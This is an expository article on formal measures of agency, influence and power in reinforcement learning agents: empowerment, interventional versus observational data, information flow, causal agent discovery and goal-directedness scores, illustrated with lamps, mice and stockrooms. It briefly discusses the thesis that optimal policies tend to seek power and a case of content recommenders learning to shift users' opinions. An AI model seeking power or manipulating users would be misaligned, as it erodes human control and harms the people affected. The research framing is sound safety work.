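# Defining and measuring causal agency and power in reinforcement learning agents

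## What do "agency" and "power" mean for a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns what to do from the results of its own actions. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. Agency here means a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Researchers commonly use "power" to mean either how much difference an agent's actions could make to what happens next or how well the agent could reach whatever goals it might have. Much of the interest in agency and power comes from AI safety, where people want to know whether a trained system is pursuing a goal, whether it is gathering the means to do so, and how much control the humans around it still have.

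Research on agency and power in learning agents grew out of separate lines of work. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) used channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory, to measure how much control an animal or robot has over what it will later sense. The aim was to find a general drive that could help an organism survive without a purpose-built reward for every situation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) started from causal models, which represent what would change if someone set a variable by hand, and gave what it describes as the first formal causal definition of agents. A third line came from a dispute over whether highly intelligent systems would tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell had suggested that they would, while sceptics suspected that the worry projected human instincts onto machines. *Optimal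 Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responded with theorems about which behaviour is optimal for most goals. Researchers have begun to connect these lines. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proved inequalities that relate the communication-based measure to a goal-based one.

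### The loop between agent and environment

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, divides time into steps. At each step the agent receives the current state s and chooses an action a, and one step later it is in the next state s'. The agent's policy gives the probability that it chooses each action in each state. The environment's transition rule, written p(s'|s,a), gives the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s.

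States, actions and a transition rule make up a controlled Markov process. "Markov" means that the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. Most work in reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number the agent receives at each step and tries to accumulate, which gives a Markov decision process. Influence can be defined without a reward, since an agent may be able to change a great deal whether or not it is rewarded for doing so.

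According to the textbook chapter, the new state is only "in part" a consequence of the action. In one of its examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. If it searches for cans on a low battery, the battery may die, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The transition rule therefore gives some probability to moving from "low" to "high" under the action "search". It gives probability 1 to the same move under the action "recharge", when the robot drives itself back to base. The two entries have the same form, although a person does the work in the first case and the robot gets itself charged in the second. The rule p(s'|s,a) combines the effect of the action with everything else that influences the next state, and no single entry separates them. It helps to compare different actions in the same state and see how much the probabilities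 of the next states change.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the same rule as a function of the current state, the action, and random noise. The agent usually does not know this function. If it did, and the problem were small, it could compute the best policy directly. Instead, it has samples, each recording a state, the action it took, and what followed. From these it has to work out both how the world behaves and how its own actions contribute to that behaviour.

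Often the agent sees only an observation of the state, which may be partial or noisy. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so an image of a door could come from many different places, each of which may call for a different action. This richer model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP has to act on a memory of what it has seen and done, or on a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in.

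The textbook's convention for separating an agent from its environment is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. A robot's motors and joints are therefore part of the environment, as are a person's muscles. The robot's action is the voltage sent to the motor, and the arm's movement is a consequence of that action. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, since someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

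### A lamp with an unreliable switch

The running example is a small environment in which the agent sets a switch to on or off at each step. With probability k, the lamp follows the switch. Otherwise, a fair coin flip determines whether the lamp is on or off, regardless of the switch. The agent can always see the lamp, and the lamp's earlier states don't affect its current one.

| k | What decides the lamp | Chance it is lit, switch on | Chance it is lit, switch off |
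|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always the coin | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | The switch half the time, the coin half the time | 75% | 25% |
| 0.8 | The switch four times in five, the coin once in five | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | Always the switch | 100% | 0% |

The switch does nothing at k = 0 and works like an ordinary light switch at k = 1. In between, chance agreement can look like control. With k = 0.8, the lamp agrees with the switch nine times in ten, but the switch accounts for only eight of those nine and the coin accounts for the other. The gap between the last two columns is always exactly k, so an agent that knew both columns could subtract one from the other to find how much the lamp depends on the switch.

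The agent does not know them. Suppose k is 0.5 and the agent always leaves the switch on. It sees the lamp lit about three quarters of the time, which is also what it would see if the lamp lit that often regardless of the switch. To learn anything about its own influence, the agent has to try "off" as well. Even then, a small number of trials can mislead it. With a dummy switch, the lamp and switch still agree in at least eight of ten trials about 5.5% of the time, which would look like good evidence of control the agent does not have.

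### Three questions

In ordinary speech, people don't distinguish between whether a system is an agent, how much it could influence, and what it could achieve. Much confusion about AI systems comes from using evidence about one of these questions to answer another.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions for agency, taken largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal or norm, and adjusts what it does in light of that goal. These conditions are easy to satisfy on paper. Abel and colleagues point out that one can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° as having the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. If any behaviour counts as pursuing some goal,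 calling a system an agent doesn't distinguish it from anything else.

Observing a system more closely may not show whether it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal if judged by its effect on the flow of water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if its customers became more sensitive to it and the firm found out. Their definition builds on this difference, which appears only when one considers how the system would behave in a different world, and a formal model is needed to specify which changes to the world count. They also give a practical reason for the formality. Advanced reinforcement learning systems can consist of several parts, such as one that acts and one that learns, none of which is an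 agent on its own. Analysts often just assume a causal model of the whole system, and a wrong model can lead to a wrong conclusion about safety.

Influence is much more common than agency. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. Rain also makes the grass green, but it would fall even if the grass needed no water, whereas Mr Jones would probably leave the sprinkler off. Whether there can be agency without influence depends more on the definition. MacDermott and colleagues say that if the sprinkler breaks, Mr Jones has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) suggests making influence part of the definition,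 so that a system is an agent exactly when its observations can affect its actions and its actions can affect its observations.

Counting an agent's available actions fails as a general measure of its influence, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. A similar count is useful in board games. Klyubin and colleagues mention that strategy in Othello advanced when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) gives an extreme example of the problem: an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control, while one that can reliably bring about two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from. The lamp at k = 0 is a simpler example of an agent's actions all leading to the same result.

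A measure of influence must also specify which results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page showing, but the two feel different to the reader. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent can later perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the effect, even indirectly, it does not count toward the patient's control.

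Finally, influence in this sense concerns what an agent could do, which may be far more than it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) open their survey *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a parked car with a full tank could do more than the same car with an empty one.

Achievement depends on goals, and Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. This fits the saying that money is power and the observation that a physically restrained person has little. An agent can have influence without achievement, or the reverse. At k = 1 the agent has complete control of the lamp, but that control doesn't help if all it wants is a warmer room. At k = 0 it has no control, yet an agent that wants the lamp lit still gets that outcome half the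 time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a similar point about people, who care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle is. They argue for a formal measure because human control over AI systems may erode through many transfers that each look unremarkable. Detecting such a gradual loss requires a quantity to track over time.

### Information, from a coin to a channel

The measures of influence rest on three ideas from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before one looks. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

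H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. A two-headed coin has none.

Now take a worn switch that controls a fan. "Off" always works. "On" starts the fan only half the time. Let somebody set the switch by tossing a fair coin. The fan then runs a quarter of the time, and the entropy of its state is 0.81 bits. Suppose one learns the position of the switch. If it is off, the fan is certainly still and no uncertainty remains. If it is on, the fan is as likely to run as not, and a full bit remains. On average that leaves 0.5 bits, a quantity known as the conditional entropy H(Y|X), with X for the switch and Y for the fan. The difference is the mutual information:

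I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

This is how much knowing the switch tells one, on average, about the fan.

The mutual information depends on how people use the switch as well as on how worn it is. If they set it to "on" nine times in ten, the mutual information drops to 0.09 bits. If they always leave it on, it is zero, because the setting never varies. It is highest, at 0.32 bits, when they choose "on" 40% of the time, slightly less than half because "on" is the unreliable setting. This maximum over all ways of using the input is the channel capacity, which depends only on the switch and the fan. Shannon showed that over many uses, with a suitable code, a person at the switch could send messages to a person watching the fan at any rate below 0.32 bits per use, with as few errors as they liked.

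Empowerment applies this to an agent, with its possible actions as the input and what it later senses as the output. Capacity suits this purpose because it describes what the agent could do and because, as Klyubin and colleagues note, it assumes complete control over the input. Mutual information doesn't assume such control, and it is symmetric, so observing either the switch or the fan provides 0.31 bits of information about the other. Someone with only a long list of switch positions and fan states could calculate that number correctly without knowing whether the switch drives the fan, the fan drives the switch, or a timer drives both.

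## When does a correlation between actions and outcomes show influence?

A log of actions and results gives p(s'|a), the proportion of times that state s' followed action a. Statisticians call this the observational distribution. What an agent can bring about depends instead on the interventional distribution, p(s'|do(a)), which is the probability of s' when someone sets the action to a from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. The do(a) notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate the difference with visits to the doctor. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill, so p(ill|visit) is high. Making somebody visit a doctor doesn't make them ill, so p(ill|do(visit)) is the ordinary rate of illness.

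A structural causal model makes the difference precise. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines it by four parts: background variables from outside the model, variables inside the model, a function that computes each inside variable from the others, and a probability distribution over the background variables. An intervention replaces the function that sets the action with a fixed value or a new policy and leaves every other function unchanged. A controlled Markov process has no function for the action, because the agent supplies the action. Logged data, however, always come from a system that has such a function, because somebody or something chose the logged actions.

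### Two misleading logs

Suppose a hidden machine tosses a fair coin at each step. On heads it sets the switch to "on" and lights the lamp. On tails it sets the switch to "off" and leaves the lamp dark. No wire connects the two, so the model is

switch ← coin, lamp ← coin.

In the log, the switch and the lamp both follow a fair coin. They always agree and the lamp is lit half the time, so their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for a two-state lamp. If someone sets the switch by hand instead, the lamp still follows the coin and is lit half the time in either switch position, so the switch has no influence on the lamp.

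Now take a lamp that always obeys its switch (k = 1) and a policy that always presses "on":

switch ← on, lamp ← switch.

Every entry in the log is "on, lit", so the mutual information between the switch position and the lamp's state is 0 bits. But turning the switch off would turn off the lamp, and an agent that chose between the two positions at random would have 1 bit of influence at each step.

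| | Coin sets switch and lamp | Working switch, always on |
|---|---|---|
| Lit when the log has "on" | 100% | 100% |
| Lit when the log has "off" | 0% | No data |
| Lit under do(on) | 50% | 100% |
| Lit under do(off) | 50% | 0% |
| Mutual information in the log | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Mutual information if someone sets the switch at random | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Without further assumptions, such logs put only loose limits on influence. In the coin-driven log, the switch was on in half of the steps and the lamp was lit in all of those, so forcing the switch on would have changed nothing in them. In the other half, forcing it on might or might not have lit the lamp. So p(lit|do(on)) lies between 50% and 100%, and by the same reasoning p(lit|do(off)) lies between 0% and 50%. The log is therefore consistent with a switch that has no effect and with one that fully controls the lamp. In the always-on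 log, p(lit|do(on)) is 100%, but p(lit|do(off)) could be anything from 0% to 100%. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't narrow these ranges.

### When is it enough to condition on the state?

The coin is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. If the log includes it, one can compare switch positions among steps with the same coin result, provided that both positions occur. Suppose the machine is less strict and presses "on" 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails, while the lamp follows the coin as before. A typical hundred steps would be:

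| Coin | Switch | Lamp | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | On | Lit | 45 |
| Heads | Off | Lit | 5 |
| Tails | On | Dark | 5 |
| Tails | Off | Dark | 45 |

Without the coin column, the lamp is lit in 90% of the "on" steps and 10% of the "off" steps, which comes to 0.53 bits of mutual information. The k = 0.8 lamp gives exactly the same figures when someone operates its switch at random. With the coin column, the switch clearly makes no difference. Averaging over the coin gives

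p(lit|do(on)) = Σ_c p(c) p(lit|on, c) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

and "off" gives the same. This calculation is known as backdoor adjustment. Inverse probability weighting gets the same answer by counting a step more heavily when its action was unlikely. To evaluate "always on", one divides the 45 lit steps by 0.9 and the 5 dark steps by 0.1, which gives 50 of each.

Bareinboim and colleagues state two general conditions under which one can work out, from a log of action sequences, how well a policy would do without running it. The first is that there is no unmeasured confounder, meaning that the recorded history contains every cause of each action except random noise that affects nothing else. The second is positivity, meaning that every action has some chance of occurring after every history. The original coin machine violates positivity because its switch is on exactly when the coin shows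 heads. Even with a log that included the coin, one couldn't tell whether the lamp follows the coin or the switch.

Both conditions matter in a hockey example from Schulte and Poupart. Half of the players are healthy, and a player near the goal shoots only if healthy. The goalkeeper is also healthy half the time, and a healthy player's shot goes in unless the goalkeeper is healthy. A coach who can't see the players' health observes that half of the shots go in. If the coach ordered everyone near the goal to shoot, only a quarter would go in, because the injured half of the players would miss. Recording health would remove the confounder, but injured players never shoot in the log, so the claim that they would miss is an assumption of the model.

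Confounding can make the worse of two actions look better. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Suppose treatment 0 would cure the youngest 40% of all patients and treatment 1 only the youngest 30%. Treatment 0 is better, but none of the patients who get it recover, compared with 37.5% of those who get treatment 1.

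In reinforcement learning it is tempting to think that the state takes care of all this, since by definition it contains everything about the past that matters. But a hidden influence can act on the present action and the next state at once. In another example from the same paper, a manager sees whether a stockroom is full or empty and decides whether to order. The order normally matches the stock level, and the room is normally full the next day if it was full already or if an order came in. An operating error, absent from the log, flips both the manager's decision and the next day's stock. The numbers are artificial (errors happen on nine days in ten, and customer demand flips the stock again on one day in ten), but the model's equations allow an exact comparison:

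| Stock today | Order? | Chance of full stock tomorrow, from the log | Chance if someone sets the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 10% | 82% |
| Empty | Yes | 10% | 18% |
| Full | No | 10% | 18% |
| Full | Yes | 90% | 18% |

An analyst who conditioned on the state, meaning whether the room is empty or full, would misjudge the order's effect in both cases. The order has a large effect only when the room is empty, but it appears to have one only when the room is full.

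Bareinboim and colleagues prove that more logged data can't solve this problem. For any decision process of this kind in which hidden common causes are possible, there is another with the same logged transition probabilities but different interventional ones. Causal knowledge can help, often in the form of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and marks where hidden common causes may exist. Such diagrams show when an adjustment like the one for the coin is valid, and in some cases they identify an effect even though confounders remain hidden. When they don't identify the effect, the log may still provide bounds on it. An agent can start from these bounds and use its own experiments to settle what remains uncertain, instead of testing everything from scratch. Much of the 2026 introduction covers this combination of logged data and experiment.

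### Why an agent's own experience is different

Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning that the agent acts and learns from what follows. Schulte and Poupart argue that in this setting ordinary conditional probabilities are already causal. An agent that generates its own data learns from the same observations it acted on, so it has access to every cause of its actions. Once one conditions on all the causes of an action, it makes no difference whether one observes the action or sets it:

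p(s'|o, b, a) = p(s'|o, b, do(a)),

where o is what the agent observes and b is its belief about what it can't observe. The equation holds because an intervention only cuts the links from the causes to the action, and cutting those links changes nothing when the values at both ends are already given. The order of events rules out the remaining possibility, that the outcome caused the action.

The agent doesn't need to see everything that affects the outcome. The hockey player can't tell whether the goalkeeper is healthy, but the goalkeeper's health doesn't affect the decision to shoot, so it doesn't confound the result. Random exploration is harmless for the same reason. Learning from stored experience is also harmless, as long as the agent's earlier policies used the same observations.

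When an agent learns from somebody else's experience, the data can be confounded. Schulte and Poupart adapt an example in which a driving program learns from drone footage that shows the positions of cars but not their brake lights. The human drivers braked partly because of those lights, which also signalled danger, so the program's data have a hidden confounder. Logged data don't have this problem if nothing is hidden, as in recorded games of Go. Schulte and Poupart conclude that the two distributions can differ only when the data come from another policy and part of the state is hidden. The hidden state has to include influences such as the manager's operating errors, even when the recorded states look complete.

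The main assumption is that an agent has access to the causes of its own actions. Bareinboim has questioned this with the example of a gambler whose choices depend on how drunk he is. Schulte and Poupart reply that a computer program's interface defines its inputs, so the causes of its decisions are unlikely to be hidden from it. This argument is convincing for a program that stores everything it acts on. But some programs act on a memory of past events and save only the current observation for later learning, and the missing memory can confound their data.

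Their argument also doesn't help an online agent that never tries "off". Its data has no confounder, but the agent still has no estimate of p(lit|do(off)).

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2008), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, turned the distinction between observing and intervening into a measure in bits. They took the formula for mutual information and replaced the observed distributions of the outcome with interventional ones:

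I(A→S') = Σ_a p(a) Σ_s' p(s'|do(a)) log₂ [ p(s'|do(a)) / Σ_a' p(a') p(s'|do(a')) ].

Information flow is the mutual information between actions and outcomes when an experimenter draws actions from p(a) and imposes them on the system. For the coin-driven lamp, p(s'|do(a)) is the same for both switch positions, so the information flow is 0 bits. Unlike mutual information, information flow has a direction. If a switch controls a lamp, information flows from the switch to the lamp but not back, because forcing the lamp on wouldn't move the switch.

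For the switch that is always on, the formula also gives 0 bits if p(a) is the logged frequency of each action, because "off" then has probability 0. Measuring the switch's influence requires a different distribution over actions, and a uniform one gives the correct value of 1 bit here. Empowerment uses whichever distribution gives the largest value, so *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes it as the "maximal potential causal flow" from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings.

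The answer can also depend on whether one takes the state into account. Suppose a lamp is lit when the switch is on and a coin shows tails, or when the switch is off and the coin shows heads. Someone who sets the switch without seeing the coin gets a lit lamp half the time in either position, so the flow is 0 bits. If the coin result is known, the switch determines whether the lamp is lit, and the flow is 1 bit. Ay and Polani's measure has a conditional version for such cases. If an agent sees the coin and always keeps the lamp lit, its log will show no correlation between switch and lamp, even though the agent uses both positions and fully controls the lamp.

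### Influence in a particular state

A robot arm can move an object only when the object is within reach. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to detect such situations so that a robot could learn more from them. For a state s and one part of the world j, such as the object's position, they define causal action influence as

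C^j(s) = I(S'_j; A | S = s) = E_{a∼π} [ D_KL( p(s'_j|s,a) ‖ p(s'_j|s) ) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are the same. For each action, we calculate the divergence between the prediction for the object given that action and the average prediction over all actions. The measure is the average of these divergences, so it is zero if the robot's choice makes no difference to the object.

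The policy π in the formula is uniform over actions, regardless of which policy collected the data. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if any policy reveals an influence, so does every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. A policy that never takes some actions can miss the influence, as with the switch that is always on. The amount of influence measured still depends on the action distribution. If only one of a hundred buttons opens a door, pressing buttons uniformly at random gives 0.08 bits, while someone who knows the right button can choose whether the door opens, which gives 1 bit. The measure is therefore a lower bound on one-step empowerment toward the same object.

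Causal action influence applies to situations and can't assign responsibility to individual actions. If an arm next to an object moves away, the object stays where it is, but a push would have moved it. Under the test that Seitzer and colleagues adopt, moving away therefore counts as a cause of the object's position, just as pushing it would.

One test of the measure used a simulated arm that has to pick up an object and move it. A neural network learned to predict the object's next position, and the program compared the network's predictions for 64 random actions. Given one state in which the arm could affect the object and one in which it couldn't, the measure ranked the two correctly 97% of the time. Ranking states by how unpredictable the object was gave the correct order 84% of the time, and checking for physical contact did so 79% of the time. The correct answers came from a geometric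 approximation of the arm's reach, so these figures are approximate.

The measure also helped the arm learn. With causal action influence as its only reward, the arm learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When the measure was added as a bonus to the task's own reward, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than with the same algorithm without the bonus. In a separate test, replaying past attempts more often if the arm had more influence in them made learning 1.5 to 2.5 times faster than with a standard method of choosing which experiences to replay. These gains are good evidence that the measure identifies useful situations, at least in simulated manipulation tasks where the designers had already specified which object mattered.

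The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) presented the measure as a way to guide a learner toward states where it has more influence. Seitzer and colleagues state, as one of their assumptions, that the robot observes the full state, and later work on confounding shows how much depends on this. The formula uses p(s'|s,a), which equals p(s'|s,do(a)) only if no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. Applied to the stockroom manager's log, it would give 0.53 bits when the room is full, although ordering has no effect then, and 0 bits when the room is empty, although the true value is 0.32 bits.

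## What makes a system an agent and not only a cause?

A falling book can hit a light switch and turn on a lamp just as a finger can, so influence alone doesn't separate an agent from any other cause. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. If someone rewired the lamp so that "off" lit it, a person who wanted light would soon start pressing "off", while a timer that turns the switch on every evening would keep doing so.

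### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right (D), but there is ice on the floor. Its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The causal graph is

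D → X → U.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 70%. Changing the ice or the cheese can reverse the better choice:

| What changes | p | q | Chance of cheese, choosing right | Chance of cheese, choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| The cheese is usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| The ice usually reverses the move | 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
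| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

D, X and U are object variables, which take a new value each time the mouse runs. The numbers p and q describe how the world works across runs. Kenton and colleagues pair every object variable with a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which stands for the rule that sets the object variable. Here X̃ is the slipperiness p, Ũ is the cheese's usual location q, and D̃ is the mouse's policy.

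An experimenter can intervene on either kind of variable. Picking the mouse up and putting it in the left-hand square is an intervention on X, which changes one run without changing any of the rules. If the experimenter instead treats the floor so that the mouse usually slips, that is an intervention on X̃, and it lasts for all runs, so the mouse can learn about it. To measure the effect on D̃, the experimenter waits until the mouse's learning has settled and then records how it chooses. The definition depends on this opportunity to learn, because even a very capable mouse won't adapt to a change it never finds out about.

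### How the procedure finds decisions and goals

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure that uses experiments to produce a graph of agents. For each pair of variables, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. In the mouse example, this gives arrows from X̃ to D̃ and from Ũ to D̃, because the mouse's policy changes with both the ice and the cheese.

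The mouse cares about the ice only because of the cheese. The procedure detects this by looking for what Kenton and colleagues call terminal arrows. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it remains when W no longer affects anything downstream and disappears when V no longer affects anything downstream. The arrow from the cheese's location to the policy meets the first condition because nothing lies downstream of U. It meets the second because a mouse whose choices no longer moved it would have no reason to respond to the cheese's location. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first condition, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once its own position no longer affects whether it eats.

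An object variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Terminal arrows also link each decision to its utility, so they show which variables belong to the same agent. For the mouse, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is only a means. If no mechanism responds to any other, the procedure finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

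Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure's result is correct under five assumptions. Two especially demanding ones are that agents always respond optimally and that the experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. A third excludes agents that share a utility. If a robot and a human both try to satisfy the same human preferences, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent. Few systems outside a simulator would allow all these experiments, so the procedure is most useful for checking whether a proposed model of a system makes sense.

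One such check concerns content recommenders, which might learn to shift people's opinions to make their clicks more predictable. An earlier proposal was to reward the recommender for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would bring no benefit. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore be adapting to its own influence on people, which the original graph didn't show.

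### Is a trained policy an agent?

Suppose a technician modifies a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues conclude that a reinforcement learning policy generally isn't an agent once training stops, but that the training process is. They accept that this is inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

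Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, examines how an agent can arise from a learning process whose individual steps have no goal. He describes a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward. After each choice, a fixed rule computes its new policy from the old policy, the action and the reward. The odds of reward affect the policy only through the rewards the learner receives. If one option gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, a good learner will eventually settle on the better one. If the odds had been swapped, it would have settled on the other.

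Once learning has converged, one can replace the individual learning steps with a single arrow from the odds of reward to the policy. Ånestrand calls the result a temporally abstracted model. The same kind of arrow marks the mouse's choice as a decision, but this one summarises many mechanical updates. It depends on convergence because a learner that stuck with whichever option first gave a reward would respond only weakly to the odds.

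A trained policy with a memory is a harder case. Its weights may be fixed, yet it could detect during a run that the ice reverses its moves and start choosing the opposite direction. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether one treats the ice as a mechanism or as something the policy observes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a general form of this objection. The paper shows that one can draw essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them.

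Repeated runs provide a partial answer, because a mechanism is then whatever stays fixed while the system has time to learn. But the answer depends on what the modeler counts as one run. The policy with a memory never changes if a run is a whole episode, but it adapts and can qualify as an agent if a run is a short stretch within an episode. The choice of variables matters in a similar way.

### Does a goal explain the behaviour?

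Another approach is to assess how well a goal explains the system's behavior, without experimenting on its mechanisms. It comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that people can reasonably treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict what it does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this a contest between two kinds of explanation. A device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent is something that pursues a goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. Let M_d be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over many possible devices, and M_g the same average over many possible goals and error rates. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

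P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tested the formula in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons, and the possible devices responded only to the square ahead and their own last move. For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the formula favoured a device over an agent by more than 200 million to one. For a system that went straight to a balloon, it favoured an agent by about 940 to one. It favoured an agent even for a system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids like this one.

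The result depends on which devices and goals the observer considers, and how likely the observer thinks each one is at the start. If the devices include every possible computer program, some of them contain a complete planner, which limits how much better the agent explanation can do than the device explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, which weakens this limit. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

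MacDermott and colleagues give a score instead of a probability. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system chooses at random, and the other that it pursues a utility function U with some level of competence β. For a single decision d in situation s, the goal-based prediction is

π_β(d|s) ∝ exp(β E[U|d,s]),

which is uniform at β = 0 and approaches perfect optimisation as β grows. The score is the improvement in prediction at the best-fitting β:

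MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_β(D|Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, Pa_D is what the system observes before each one, and |D| is the number of options. In the paper's mouse example, this time without ice, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Random guessing has a loss of 1 bit per move and the best goal-based prediction has a loss of 0.72 bits, so the mouse's score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would get the maximum score of 1 bit.

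MEG is zero if the system can't affect U, but otherwise it doesn't depend on how much influence the system has. Suppose the agent from the lamp example wants the lamp lit and always leaves the switch on. At k = 0 its score is 0, because the switch does nothing. At k = 0.01 its score is 1 bit per decision, because "on" is the only optimal choice even though it hardly helps. A system that always does the worst possible thing also gets the maximum score, because the goal predicts its behaviour equally well.

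We can compare the three criteria by observing ten runs of MacDermott and colleagues' mouse, with the cheese on each side five times, alongside two toys that can't learn. One toy is wired to move toward the smell of cheese, and the other always goes right. For Orseau and colleagues' formula, we assume that the only goal is cheese and that a device is any rule for moving left or right depending on the cheese's side.

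| System | Agent according to Kenton and colleagues? | Probability of being an agent, Orseau and colleagues | MEG toward cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that has learned to move toward cheese and can relearn | Yes | 77% | 1 bit |
| Toy wired to move toward cheese | No | 77% | 1 bit |
| Toy that always goes right | No | 1% | 0 bits |

The behavioural measures can't distinguish the learning mouse from the toy wired to behave the same way. Orseau and colleagues consider this reasonable, citing the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as an example. The network only reacts to the board and has a huge number of weights, but "it wants to win" describes it very simply.

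If the cheese were on the right every time, the toy that always goes right would also get 1 bit of MEG, although it ignores the cheese. Orseau and colleagues' formula would then give exactly 50% whatever the toy did, because "goes right" is as simple an explanation as "wants the cheese". Kenton and colleagues had already objected that this earlier method can't work when there are very few possible behaviours, and that it can mistake an accidentally optimal object for an agent. Moving the cheese would show whether the toy was following it. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG covers only the conditions in which the system operates, and suggest that measuring it after interventions might distinguish true goals from accidental ones.

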